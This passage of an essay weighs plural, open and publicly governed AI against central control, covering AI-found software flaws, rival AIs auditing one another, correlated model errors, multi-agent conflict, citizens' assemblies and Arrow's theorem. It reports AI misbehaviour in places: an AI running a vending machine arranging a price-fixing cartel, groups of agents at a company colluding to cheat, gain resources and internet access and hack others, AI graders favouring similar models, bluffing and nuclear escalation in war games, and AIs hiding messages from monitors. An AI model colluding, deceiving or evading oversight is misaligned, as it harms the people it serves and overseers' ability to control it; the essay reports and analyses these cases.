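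These measures would also help against natural diseases, so they are worth having whoever controls AI. But they take a long time to build. A country might need decades to improve the ventilation in all its buildings, while a model can spread around the world in a day. The argument for spreading AI is therefore weakest before the defences exist, at least for models that could help design a pathogen.

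Some proposals would spread certain AI abilities and hold back others. Antirez notes that developers could leave certain branches of science out of an open model's training data while keeping it useful for other work. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes openness only where people can manage the risks responsibly, along with monitoring and public investment in resilience. Both approaches give up part of the simple case for many competing AIs, because somebody has to decide which abilities are too dangerous to publish.

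### Software security as a test

The claim about defenders can be tested in computer security, because AI is already very good at finding flaws in software. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic found its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation state. The following month Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to the model so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

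The number of software flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

The steady share counts against the fear that AI would let attackers exploit almost every flaw anyone found. But because the total doubled, a share of 1.4 per cent implies that attackers exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with roughly 700 of those recorded in 2025. Neither number measures the damage, since one flaw in a widely used program can matter more than a thousand in obscure ones. Many of the flaws also existed for years before anyone recorded them, so the larger count partly reflects better knowledge of old dangers.

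Finding a flaw helps defenders only if somebody fixes it. Large companies can do this quickly. Microsoft repaired more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Elsewhere, repairs have fallen far behind discoveries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical VulnCheck review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. That is a repair rate of about 4 per cent, although some of the reports were recent and a maintainer may fix a flaw before the list records it.

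Naam could reasonably reply that those maintainers also need better AI to write and test the repairs. That would help, but users still have to install the repairs, and a hospital or power company may be unable to interrupt an old system. Peterson and colleagues noticed a similar delay long before AI could find flaws at this scale. Researchers had known since the 1960s and 1970s how to build much safer computers, for example by giving each program only the permissions it needs. Companies rarely used these methods because they would have had to replace software worth trillions of dollars.

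It is also unclear how far the events of 2026 support wide access, because Anthropic gave defenders a head start by restricting access. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this point in *AI #197* about advances in cryptography that, in December 2026, led the US government and several large companies to urge a rapid change to new encryption methods. He thinks some new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. That lead may soon matter less for hacking, because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*.

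The evidence so far supports giving defenders early access to new capabilities, then giving everyone access once defenders have had time to make repairs. It does not support releasing every new capability to everyone at once, because a maintainer with a backlog of thousands of flaws gains little from a tool that finds more.

### AIs that check one another

Naam would like the whole AI community to use their AIs to check one another's. A rival has reasons to look for faults that a company has reasons to overlook in its own product. The rival's AI can also read far more of a system's output than a human inspector could.

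In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic's *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than expected to help with misuse, and that every model tested from both companies, except OpenAI's o3, was to some degree sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user. The exercise shows that competitors can find faults in each other's models, but people designed and ran it, and both companies had to cooperate.

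An AI checker may also be too lenient towards AIs like itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues (2025) measured how often pairs of language models made the same mistakes. Models used as graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for answer quality. The study also found that models' mistakes became more alike as models became more capable.

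Checkers could also collude with the systems they are supposed to check. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a simulation in which Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had models run competing vending machines and told them to earn as much as they could. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded all three of its competitors to fix prices, at $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, although nobody had told it to form a cartel. We can't tell from one simulated run how often this would happen, and the instruction to maximise profit probably encouraged it. But the run shows that AIs can agree not to compete even when each has a reason to undercut the others.

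AIs have also colluded outside simulations. In the summer of 2026, groups of agents inside OpenAI coordinated to cheat on tasks and gain resources and internet access, and some later hacked other companies. Yudkowsky and colleagues, who want to stop the development of superintelligence, describe agents that debated, chose leaders and made sacrifices for the group. These agents came from one company, so their behaviour is better evidence about collusion among closely related AIs than among AIs from rival companies. It does count against using many copies of one model as independent guards.

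Supporters of plural AI can respond by choosing checkers that differ as much as possible, limiting their communication with the systems they inspect, and rewarding them for each fault they report. Human auditors work under similar rules. This defence would be weaker against AIs that can hide messages in ordinary text. AIs that all wanted to avoid human control might also have a reason to help each other, whoever made them.

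### One failure does not bring down everything

If the whole world relied on a single AI, one fault in it could affect everyone at once. Using a variety of AIs would limit the damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. Computers with other operating systems kept working.

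The benefit of having several AIs depends on how independent they are. Suppose two AIs each miss one attack in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same attack only one time in a hundred. If they have identical blind spots, one attack in ten will still get past both.

Today's models are less independent than their number suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public sets of test questions and a job-applicant screening task. On one of the question sets, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when their makers and designs differed.

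Similar errors among the best models are a serious problem for plural AI because those are the models people would most want as safeguards. Developers train on much of the same internet text, and some also train on answers from a rival's model. A hundred companies that adapt one open-weight model may all inherit the same hidden flaw. Still, similar errors on test questions do not mean that models will all fail in the same emergency. Even partly independent systems are better than one, and different owners can respond differently once a fault appears. A government that wanted the full benefit could not count on the market to supply enough variety and would have to pay for some, for example by funding models with different training data.

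### Threats and conflict between AIs

Having many AIs creates a danger that a single AI would not pose. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes failures to coordinate, open conflict and collusion, and notes that AIs that are safe alone may still do harm together. Dickens worries most about conflict between superintelligent AIs with different goals. They might go to war, take revenge, or threaten to cause terrible suffering to get their way and then carry out the threat.

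In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) tested how language models behave in a crisis by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated games. The models could announce one intention and then do something else, and they often bluffed. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. Threats led to retaliation more often than to surrender, and no model gave in, however badly it was losing.

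The games do not predict what an AI would do with real weapons. The models had information only about a fictional crisis, played the roles Payne assigned them, and were weaker than the best models of late 2026. But the results are evidence against the assumption that intelligent competitors will deter one another, because the conflict escalated faster when both sides had a reputation for carrying out their threats.

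Peterson and colleagues argued that even peaceful parties might attack if one side could soon gain a decisive weapon or defence. Its rivals might strike first out of fear, and it might strike before them because it expected this. The researchers proposed that all parties deploy a shared defence at the same time, with monitors that watch one another, but saw no simple way to prevent a first strike before then.

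Advocates of many competing AIs argue, more hopefully, that companies and states are already far more capable than any individual, have different goals, and mostly trade with one another instead of fighting. This is true, but companies and states are made up of people who all need food, safety and a habitable planet. AIs might not share these needs. If AIs acted faithfully for their owners, the owners' interests could do much to restrain them, so the case for many AIs still depends on developers learning to make AIs do what people intend.

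### What would change Naam's mind

The interviewers asked Naam what evidence would turn him against plural AI. He replied that he would change his view if he really believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". This condition is demanding because it excludes cases such as a terrorist using AI to make a pathogen, where the model would not have acted by itself. People could also disagree about what counts as material, since many would refuse a one per cent chance of extinction that others would accept.

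Some researchers think the world already meets the condition or soon will. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, gave a one in three chance in an interview with Patel (2026) that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. An AI that could overthrow a government without human help might not be able to cause extinction, but it would make Naam's doubts much harder to sustain. By contrast, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a technology like electricity and reject the picture of it as a separate, superintelligent species.

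Drago and Laine argue that, even if a single model could cause extinction, whether one organisation should control AI depends on how fast an AI could improve itself. If a rogue AI could become overwhelmingly powerful in days, other people's weaker AIs would be useless against it, and the world should minimise the chance that anyone creates one. If improvement took years, a rogue AI would meet more resistance in a world where many others had capable AI. They think slower improvement is more likely. Peterson and colleagues expected a sudden leap to be more likely than a gradual rise, which would make their own plan for many balanced AIs harder to carry out.

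In 2025 Buterin proposed a fallback in case of a fast rise in AI. Large AI chips would stop working unless three major international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military, all signed a permit each week. Any one of them could withhold its signature and cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two while defences caught up. The proposal would give a decentralised world a central brake that no single state controlled. *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (Dobler, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Buterin saw no realistic prospect of a brake on AI. Without one, his approach depends on building the defences before attackers have the AI to overcome them.

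## The case for putting AI's rules and pace to the public

Someone would have to decide when to use Buterin's brake on AI chips. Supporters of democratic control think the people affected by AI should make decisions like that and help decide how AI behaves. A company could keep its data centres and closed weights, but it would have to follow rules the public had made.

In the United States, a few executives and officials now make most of the decisions about AI's rules and pace. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) recounts how President Trump threatened the leading AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development. In late September 2026 he brought their leaders to Washington, where they signed a voluntary accord to regulate themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up a joint body to coordinate safety tests and incident reports.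 They modelled it on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, but unlike that organisation, the new body has no government agency overseeing it.

Austin cites polls in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to allow for safeguards. In another poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. The polls suggest the public would choose a slower pace than its government has chosen. But people can answer a poll without hearing the opposing case or thinking about what they would lose from a pause, so many supporters of public control prefer assemblies whose members study a question before they decide.

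### Why public control might be safer

The safety argument rests on three claims, each true only under certain conditions: the public bears most of the risk, varied groups catch mistakes that small ones miss, and voters can reverse a bad decision.

A company that releases a dangerous model keeps the profit if all goes well, while other people suffer most of the harm if it doesn't. Suppose a release would earn a company $20 billion but has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the release is a bad bet for the world unless customers gain more than $30 billion from it. If the company is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders can lose no more than that, so their expected loss is $10 billion and the release is a good bet for them. The people who would suffer the rest of the damage have a reason to refuse. They may still accept a risk that a cautious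 engineer would not, for instance if they are ill and hope AI will find a cure. A public vote would also leave out future generations.

The claim about mistakes has a mathematical basis in a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If three people each have a two-in-three chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 74 per cent of the time, and larger groups will do better. But if each person has only a one-in-three chance of being right, the majority of three will be right about 26 per cent of the time, and larger groups will do even worse. Adding people also helps little if everyone relies on the same misleading source. A public body therefore needs members who are well informed and who know different things. A nurse might see a danger in a hospital's use of AI that the engineers had missed.

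Voters can replace a government, repeal a rule or end a pause in AI development, but nobody can recall open weights after their release or undo an engineered pandemic. Delay can also do permanent harm, since some people may die of diseases that faster progress would have cured. Reversibility is therefore a good argument for requiring public consent before a developer takes a step that nobody can undo, but a weaker one for putting every decision about AI to a vote.

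The public could also have a claim to decide on grounds of fairness, separate from safety. If a small committee of experts made fewer dangerous mistakes than any public body could, safety alone would favour letting the committee decide, but people could still object that billions had to live with choices they had no part in. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, recently said that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. This is an objection about fairness, and it is also about safety only if the public would have chosen more carefully.

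### Bengio's case for checks on power

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, makes the safety argument with little reference to voting. He describes democracy as a system in which everyone has a voice, power is spread out, and institutions check one another. He expects authoritarian governments to make more dangerous decisions about AI because they put their own power first and nobody can correct a dictator who is sure of being right.

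Bengio compares a dictator to a machine-learning system that considers only the most likely explanation of its data. If the evidence made it 60 per cent likely that a new model was safe, such a ruler would release it. He argues that democratic decision-making is more like Bayesian reasoning, which gives weight to every plausible explanation, so the 40 per cent chance of disaster would be reason enough to wait.

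The comparison supports careful discussion more than it supports majority votes. If 60 per cent of voters think the model is safe and the rest do not, a simple vote approves its release, and the minority's doubts don't affect the outcome. Bengio also compares democracies with dictatorships, so his argument doesn't show whether a citizens' assembly would decide better than an elected government or an expert regulator.

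In 2023 he proposed a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies, which would build AI to defend humanity against rogue AI. Governments would provide most of the money but would not control the laboratories. The laboratories' own rules would forbid them to seek military or economic dominance. If one country stopped being a democracy, or one laboratory lost control of its AI, the others would have systems of similar ability. A multilateral organisation would set common safety standards and work with a body that represented all countries.

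Bengio wanted the laboratories to keep much of their research secret, so that attackers could not design ways around the defences. Secrecy makes public oversight harder, because citizens cannot judge work they are not allowed to see and would need trusted inspectors to judge it for them. He also recognised that strict licensing could give the few licensed laboratories too much power.

Bengio still considers concentrated power a catastrophic risk. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists it alongside destruction by weaker groups and loss of control to rogue AI, and calls for the world to manage advanced AI as a public good. He has become more openly critical of AI companies. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) appealed to researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work. Five days later, *Geoffrey Hinton,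 Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reported on an open letter that also called for public disclosure of security breaches involving AI.

An international regulator would provide an outside check on the companies, as Bengio's argument requires. But governments would probably appoint its staff, so ordinary citizens might still have no part in its decisions.

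### A lottery for a world assembly

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants citizens to take part directly. In a citizens' assembly, organisers pick members by lottery, usually adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. The members hear from experts, discuss the question and make recommendations. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes such assemblies, reports that the OECD had counted almost 600 by November 2021. They can also work across borders and languages. European Union institutions have run ten panels with about 2,000 randomly selected people in total, according to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a blog post in favour of the method.

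Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, proposed to apply the method to AI. Landemore would still prefer several years of meetings in as many countries as possible, but she now doubts there is time. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August 2026, therefore sets out a process with three stages:

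1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Language models turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI within months.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, send their conclusions to a global citizens' assembly, which can approve, change or replace the earlier text.

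The first stage could start soon because ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach roughly a billion people a month. It would also let the companies the constitution is meant to govern ask the questions and summarise the answers. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that 25 leading models often gave answers reflecting more extreme values than those of the average person in the 88 countries of the World Values Survey. She suggests having several models debate the draft so that people can examine where the models disagree. She wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly.

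She accepts that a text based on chatbot users would have limited legitimacy, and compares it to early democratic constitutions, which men wrote without women and later generations corrected. Those corrections took a very long time, so the precedent fits poorly with a process whose main attraction is speed.

A month later, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang (2026) turned to how fast companies should build AI. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers build AIs above a specified level of capability, in one country or worldwide. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international slowdown. Landemore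 and Tang think the race will continue anyway, because each company fears its rivals and the American and Chinese governments fear each other.

They compare the situation to the stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all work together, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare stands for the advantage one country gets by racing. The table shows illustrative payoffs for one country.

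| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country slows down | 4 | 0 |
| The country races | 3 | 3 |

A country that is certain its rival will slow down does best by slowing down too. If it isn't certain, it should slow down only if it thinks there is more than a three-in-four chance that its rival will. At exactly three in four, the expected payoff from slowing down is three-quarters of 4, or 3, the same as from not slowing down. Better information about its rival can therefore lead a country to slow down without a world government forcing it to.

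Landemore and Tang say this assurance requires verification and a witness that every side believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators much like the access an employee has, which would help with verification. But the companies hired these evaluators and defined the risks they assess, so a rival government has little reason to trust them. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments.

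The argument depends on the 3 in the lower left of the table. If a government thinks that racing while its rival slows down would bring lasting military dominance, that number might be 5. Racing would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, and no witness could change that. Trump's threat to punish companies for slowing down suggests that his administration saw the payoffs more like this in September 2026.

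The Chinese and American governments might also not both trust an assembly chosen by worldwide lottery to act as a witness. If it had 1,000 members drawn in proportion to population, about 170 would come from China and about 40 from the United States. The American government would have to accept the judgement of a body with few Americans in it, and members from authoritarian countries might be afraid to contradict their governments.

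### Where public choices can enter a model

An assembly's conclusions affect a model only if developers use them at some point in its development. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) identify a series of such points.

| Stage | What people could help decide |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | Whether anyone should build an AI for this purpose at all |
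| Data | What to collect, and what to use for training and testing |
| Labelling | Which labels to use, and what to do when the people who apply them disagree |
| Design | How much to value explainability, accessibility or a low environmental impact |
| Training objectives | How to balance accuracy, safety, fairness and cost |
| Alignment | Which principles the model should follow |
| Use | How to adjust the model's behaviour once it is running |

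Members of the public could set requirements and leave the technical design to engineers. They could say, for example, that a medical model must be able to explain its advice. Organisations with technical knowledge, such as charities or regulators, could represent them on harder questions. Bachmann and colleagues also say that some groups may deserve more weight than others at a given stage, and that people should set those weights democratically too, perhaps through a council advised by experts.

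Authorisation, the power to decide whether AI is built or used, matters most for the pace of AI. If people can choose a model's principles but have no say over whether a company builds it, they can make the model politer or less biased but can't slow the race to build AI. An international rule on pace would extend authorisation from one use of AI to a whole level of capability.

### When majorities go round in a circle

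Bachmann and colleagues analyse these decisions with social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group can combine its members' preferences. They treat a finished AI system as a function that turns people's preferences into a decision, so that researchers can test it against formal conditions, such as never choosing an option if everyone prefers another.

A familiar problem in the theory appears with only three voters. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chidi must choose between pausing more capable models, licensing a few approved companies to continue, and allowing open development by anyone.

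| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Pause | Licences | Open |
| Ben | Licences | Open | Pause |
| Chidi | Open | Pause | Licences |

Ana fears AI and wants as little of it as possible. Ben wants AI to progress under supervision. Chidi fears monopoly most, and would rather stop everyone from developing AI than leave it to a few companies.

In votes between two options, Ana and Chidi choose a pause over licences, Ana and Ben choose licences over open development, and Ben and Chidi choose open development over a pause. Whichever option the group adopts, two of its three members would prefer the same alternative.

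The person who sets the order of votes can then decide the result. If the group first votes between a pause and licences, the pause wins but then loses to open development. If it first votes between licences and open development, licences win but then lose to a pause. A chair who wanted licences would start with the vote between open development and a pause.

Developers can face the same problem when they train a model on people's ratings. They often fit a single score to each answer, with higher scores for better answers. No set of scores can put a pause above licences, licences above open development, and open development above a pause. Training will still produce a model, but its behaviour will depend on how the developer combined the ratings.

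In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting rule cannot remove the difficulty entirely. His theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. Arrow asked for a rule that meets four conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
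- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

No rule can satisfy all four.

The theorem does not imply that public decisions are meaningless or that most votes end in a circle. Majority rule works when there are only two options, or when people's preferences fit along a line and the number of voters is odd. If Chidi thought of the options as running from slow to fast, he would rank licences second, and licences would beat both alternatives by two to one. Discussion might make preferences fit along a line if it led people to agree on what the choice was about. The theorem also allows rules that use the strength of people's preferences, although voters might then exaggerate.

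Majority votes on a three-member company board can produce the same kind of cycle, so Arrow's result gives no reason to prefer experts or executives to the public. It is, however, grounds for distrusting whoever controls the agenda. An assembly could protect itself by publishing its voting rule and the order of votes in advance and letting members add options.

### What happened when companies asked the public

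AI companies have consulted the public several times since 2022. Most of the figures in the table come from Landemore, who advised OpenAI on its 2023 programme.

| Exercise | Participants | Who set the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum on harassment in virtual reality (2022) | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Meta, with Stanford University and the Behavioural Insights Team | Advice to Meta |
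| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | About 1,000 Americans | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, though participants could add principles | A research model, and one principle for Claude 3 |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI (2023) | Ten teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants | OpenAI chose the theme and the teams designed the exercises | Prototypes |
| Meta's forums on generative AI (2023 and 2024) | More than 1,000 people each time | Meta | Advice to Meta |
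| OpenAI's collective alignment survey (2025) | More than 1,000 people in several countries | OpenAI | Some changes to its rules for models |
| Anthropic's interviews (2025) | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | Anthropic | A record of how people use AI and what they hope for |

Collective Constitutional AI had the clearest effect on a real model. Staff merged similar statements from participants and rewrote them as principles before training. The resulting model was less biased, which is modest evidence that public input can improve a model as well as make its rules fairer. It doesn't show that the public would make better decisions about catastrophic risks, because the experiment didn't test such decisions.

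The 2023 experiment had little effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added a principle from the experiment, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. Landemore notes that a small internal team wrote the new constitution of January 2026, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. The later interviews included about eighty times as many people as the experiment, but the participants were not asked to write or approve rules.

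OpenAI began with a 2023 programme that paid others to design methods for gathering public input. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023), one of the resulting projects, addressed who should make decisions about AI. OpenAI also worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on a survey of 1,000 Americans. Tang's impression, in a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, was that nobody wanted OpenAI to adjust one AI for everyone without explanation. Landemore says the 2023 programme fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

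The 2025 survey was closer to an actual decision. Participants ranked possible answers to contested requests, and OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI's staff proposed changes based on the disagreements and adopted some of them.

Meta's forums involved more discussion, with people talking in small online groups about questions such as whether chatbots should disclose what they are, how they should handle cultural differences and how long they should keep data. This gave Meta more considered opinions than an ordinary survey would have, and the 2022 forum showed that thousands of people in dozens of countries can deliberate at once. But Meta chose the topics and kept the power to decide.

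The organisers of these exercises could all ignore the answers, and none asked whether the company should build its next model. The Democracy Levels framework from Ovadya and colleagues sets milestones for moving from this kind of consultation to real public control. A company could move in that direction by promising in advance to adopt certain results or to publish its reasons for rejecting them.

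Gardels, in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, describes one of the newer exercises, Engaged California, a state-run online platform where residents are discussing AI's effects on work and society. Because the state can make laws, it could do more with the results than a company that only changes its own products, though it can also ignore the results.

### Protecting minorities

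One response to Masley's fear of majority control is to let the rules differ from place to place. Landemore would publish results by region instead of averaging them. She expects more support for privacy and precaution in Western countries, and more for development and local control of data in Africa and India. Regional results would not protect a minority within a region, so people would still need rights that no vote could remove.

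Another protection is to require broad agreement. The Cooperative AI Foundation's workshop summary, *Supercooperation*, describes how Japan's Team Mirai party puts divisive questions to a direct vote and does not act without consensus. With AI, the effect of such a rule depends on what happens when people disagree. Somebody has to choose that default before the vote, and the choice may matter more than the vote itself. For example, if 60 per cent of an assembly wants a pause, companies can continue if a pause requires 75 per cent support, but have to stop if continuing requires 75 per cent.

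AI can also hide minority views when it summarises what millions of people wrote. Team Mirai uses an AI's summary of a person's opinion only after that person confirms it. This would catch many errors in individual summaries, but it wouldn't reveal whether a second AI had ignored unusual opinions when it combined them.

### Speed and expertise

The 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate took about nine months to produce their proposals in 2019 and 2020. AI companies can release several new models in that time. The essay *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests limiting assemblies to work that suits their pace. Citizens would decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and what officials may do in an emergency. Specialists would investigate incidents, and officials would respond within the agreed limits. An assembly would later review whether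 the officials had acted legitimately.

An assembly could decide in advance that if an AI agent escapes from a company's test environment, training must halt until an independent inspector approves a restart. The assembly could not meet in time to stop the escape itself, and briefing hundreds of people on how the agent escaped might help others repeat the attack. Setting rules in advance answers much of the objection that assemblies are too slow, although it relies on people to foresee roughly what kinds of emergency might occur.

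*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes several juries working in parallel on subjects such as safety and the economy, with another jury to resolve conflicts between them. Standing juries could reconvene quickly because their members would already know the subject. But they would be easier to lobby than juries with new members each time, since people would know who the members were.

Landemore's first stage would be faster than either, but it gives people little chance to learn from one another. Participants in the Cooperative AI Foundation workshop heard that AI may do more for assemblies by improving their discussions than by adding more people. If so, a chatbot survey of a billion people might be a poor substitute for several weekends of discussion among 1,000.

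Members of an assembly can learn enough to judge what level of risk is acceptable, much as jurors in a fraud trial learn some accounting. But they depend on whoever briefs them, and many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that build it. An assembly on the pace of AI would therefore need to choose some of its own witnesses and hear from experts who disagree.

### What would make anyone obey

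Landemore doesn't expect any court to enforce a global AI constitution. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades as governments and campaigners cited it. Countries that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research and to favourable deals on chips and computing power. That threat is weakest against the United States, because American companies design most of the advanced chips. She admits that many countries violate the Universal Declaration every day, and a country that ignored a limit on AI for even a year could do permanent damage.

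National citizens' assemblies have had most influence when there was a legal route for acting on their recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and 66 per cent of voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. President Macron had promised to pass on the French climate convention's proposals unfiltered, but he rejected some and his government weakened others. Taiwan's vTaiwan process, which combines online and face-to-face discussion, has led to half a dozen laws and regulations, including one on Uber, according to Tang in another transcript from the Ministry of Digital Affairs.

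Referendums carry more authority than an assembly alone, but AI may make them easier to manipulate. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, David Altman (2026) writes that political groups already use AI to draft ballot initiatives, collect signatures and persuade voters. Choosing an assembly by lottery gives some protection because nobody knows whom to persuade until the organisers announce the members.

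The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the emphasis on lotteries and deliberation, and argues that researchers should pay more attention to lasting democratic publics. Members of a temporary assembly go home when it ends, but a union, a political party or a campaign can keep up the pressure on a government that ignores its promises. An assembly would probably need such allies for its decisions to last.

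International institutions have so far moved mainly towards advisory processes. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) considered five designs for public participation, from citizens' comments on scientific reports to a global assembly. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organisers were setting up a global assembly to address climate first. In July 2026, the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to include citizens' deliberation in international AI governance, published recommendations for the next round of the UN's dialogue on the subject.

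A binding version would require legislation. A country could refuse permission to train models above a certain capability until an assembly had approved the safety conditions and inspectors had confirmed that the developer met them. Citizens would then have a veto. To slow the race between countries, the United States and China would both have to pass such a law, and each would need a way to check that the other was enforcing it.

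## The case that a single decentralised system could not be built or trusted

Public rules for AI would mostly leave a company or government in charge of running it, whereas Goertzel's plan would remove the owner altogether. Sceptics doubt that anyone could build a single, very powerful AI with no owner and still give people good reason to trust it with their safety. Their argument is about one shared system, so it has less force against Naam's world of many competing AIs, though that world has its own dangers.

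### The argument

Put together, the sceptics' objections form this argument:

1. The system must be about as capable as the best AI anyone else has. Otherwise people who want power will use something stronger, and the shared system won't be able to restrain them.
2. It must keep out bad contributions. Strangers supply its computers, data and code, and some of them will try to sabotage it or plant hidden behaviour.
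3. It must resist copying, because whoever holds a complete private copy can use it for any purpose.
4. It must stay correctable. People must be able to find a fault, repair it, and stop the system if the repair fails.
5. Its participants must govern it well. They need to make competent decisions, sometimes within hours, and prevent a small group from gaining lasting control.
6. Rivals must not overtake it, even though they don't bear the cost of these safeguards.
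7. Meeting some of these requirements makes others harder to meet.
8. A lasting failure on any one of them could make the system dangerous or irrelevant.
9. An attempt to build such a system will therefore probably fail, and the world should not rely on it for safety.

Engineers have made progress on some of the requirements separately. For instance, strangers trained the model Covenant-72B together. The more serious claim is that nobody can meet all the requirements at once.

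### How the requirements conflict

To check whether a contribution has planted a hidden behaviour, inspectors need to run the model and preferably examine its weights. But anyone who has all the weights can copy them. The network could split the weights among many machines so that nobody holds them all, but inspectors would then have to study the model without having all its weights.

Stopping the system creates a similar difficulty. If a few people hold a key that halts every machine, an attacker or a government can target those people. If there is no key, a halt depends on thousands of owners agreeing to switch off their machines, and some may refuse. The features that would prevent a hostile government from shutting down the network would also make it harder for its own members to do so.

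The network could keep out saboteurs much more easily if it admitted only people it had identified and vetted. But whoever did the vetting could shape the network's decisions by choosing its members.

Most safeguards also take time or computing power. Suppose a network and a rival company have equally powerful computers. The network uses a fifth of its power to check participants' work by repeating it. In every 16-week cycle, it also stops training for four weeks while members discuss the next version and vote. It will therefore do only 60 per cent as much training as the company. It could keep training during the vote, but members would then have less say over what it was making.

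The network might instead avoid being overtaken by preventing anyone else from building a stronger AI. It would then be close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and a group that took control of its votes would gain power over the whole world.

Supporters can look for an acceptable balance between these trade-offs. Goertzel would tolerate copies as long as they fell far behind the network, and better cryptography might let inspectors test weights without being able to take them. Nobody has proved that such a balance is impossible, but nobody has demonstrated one with a leading model either. A project that asks for the world's trust has to do more than show that its goals don't contradict each other.

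### Why likely steps can make an unlikely plan

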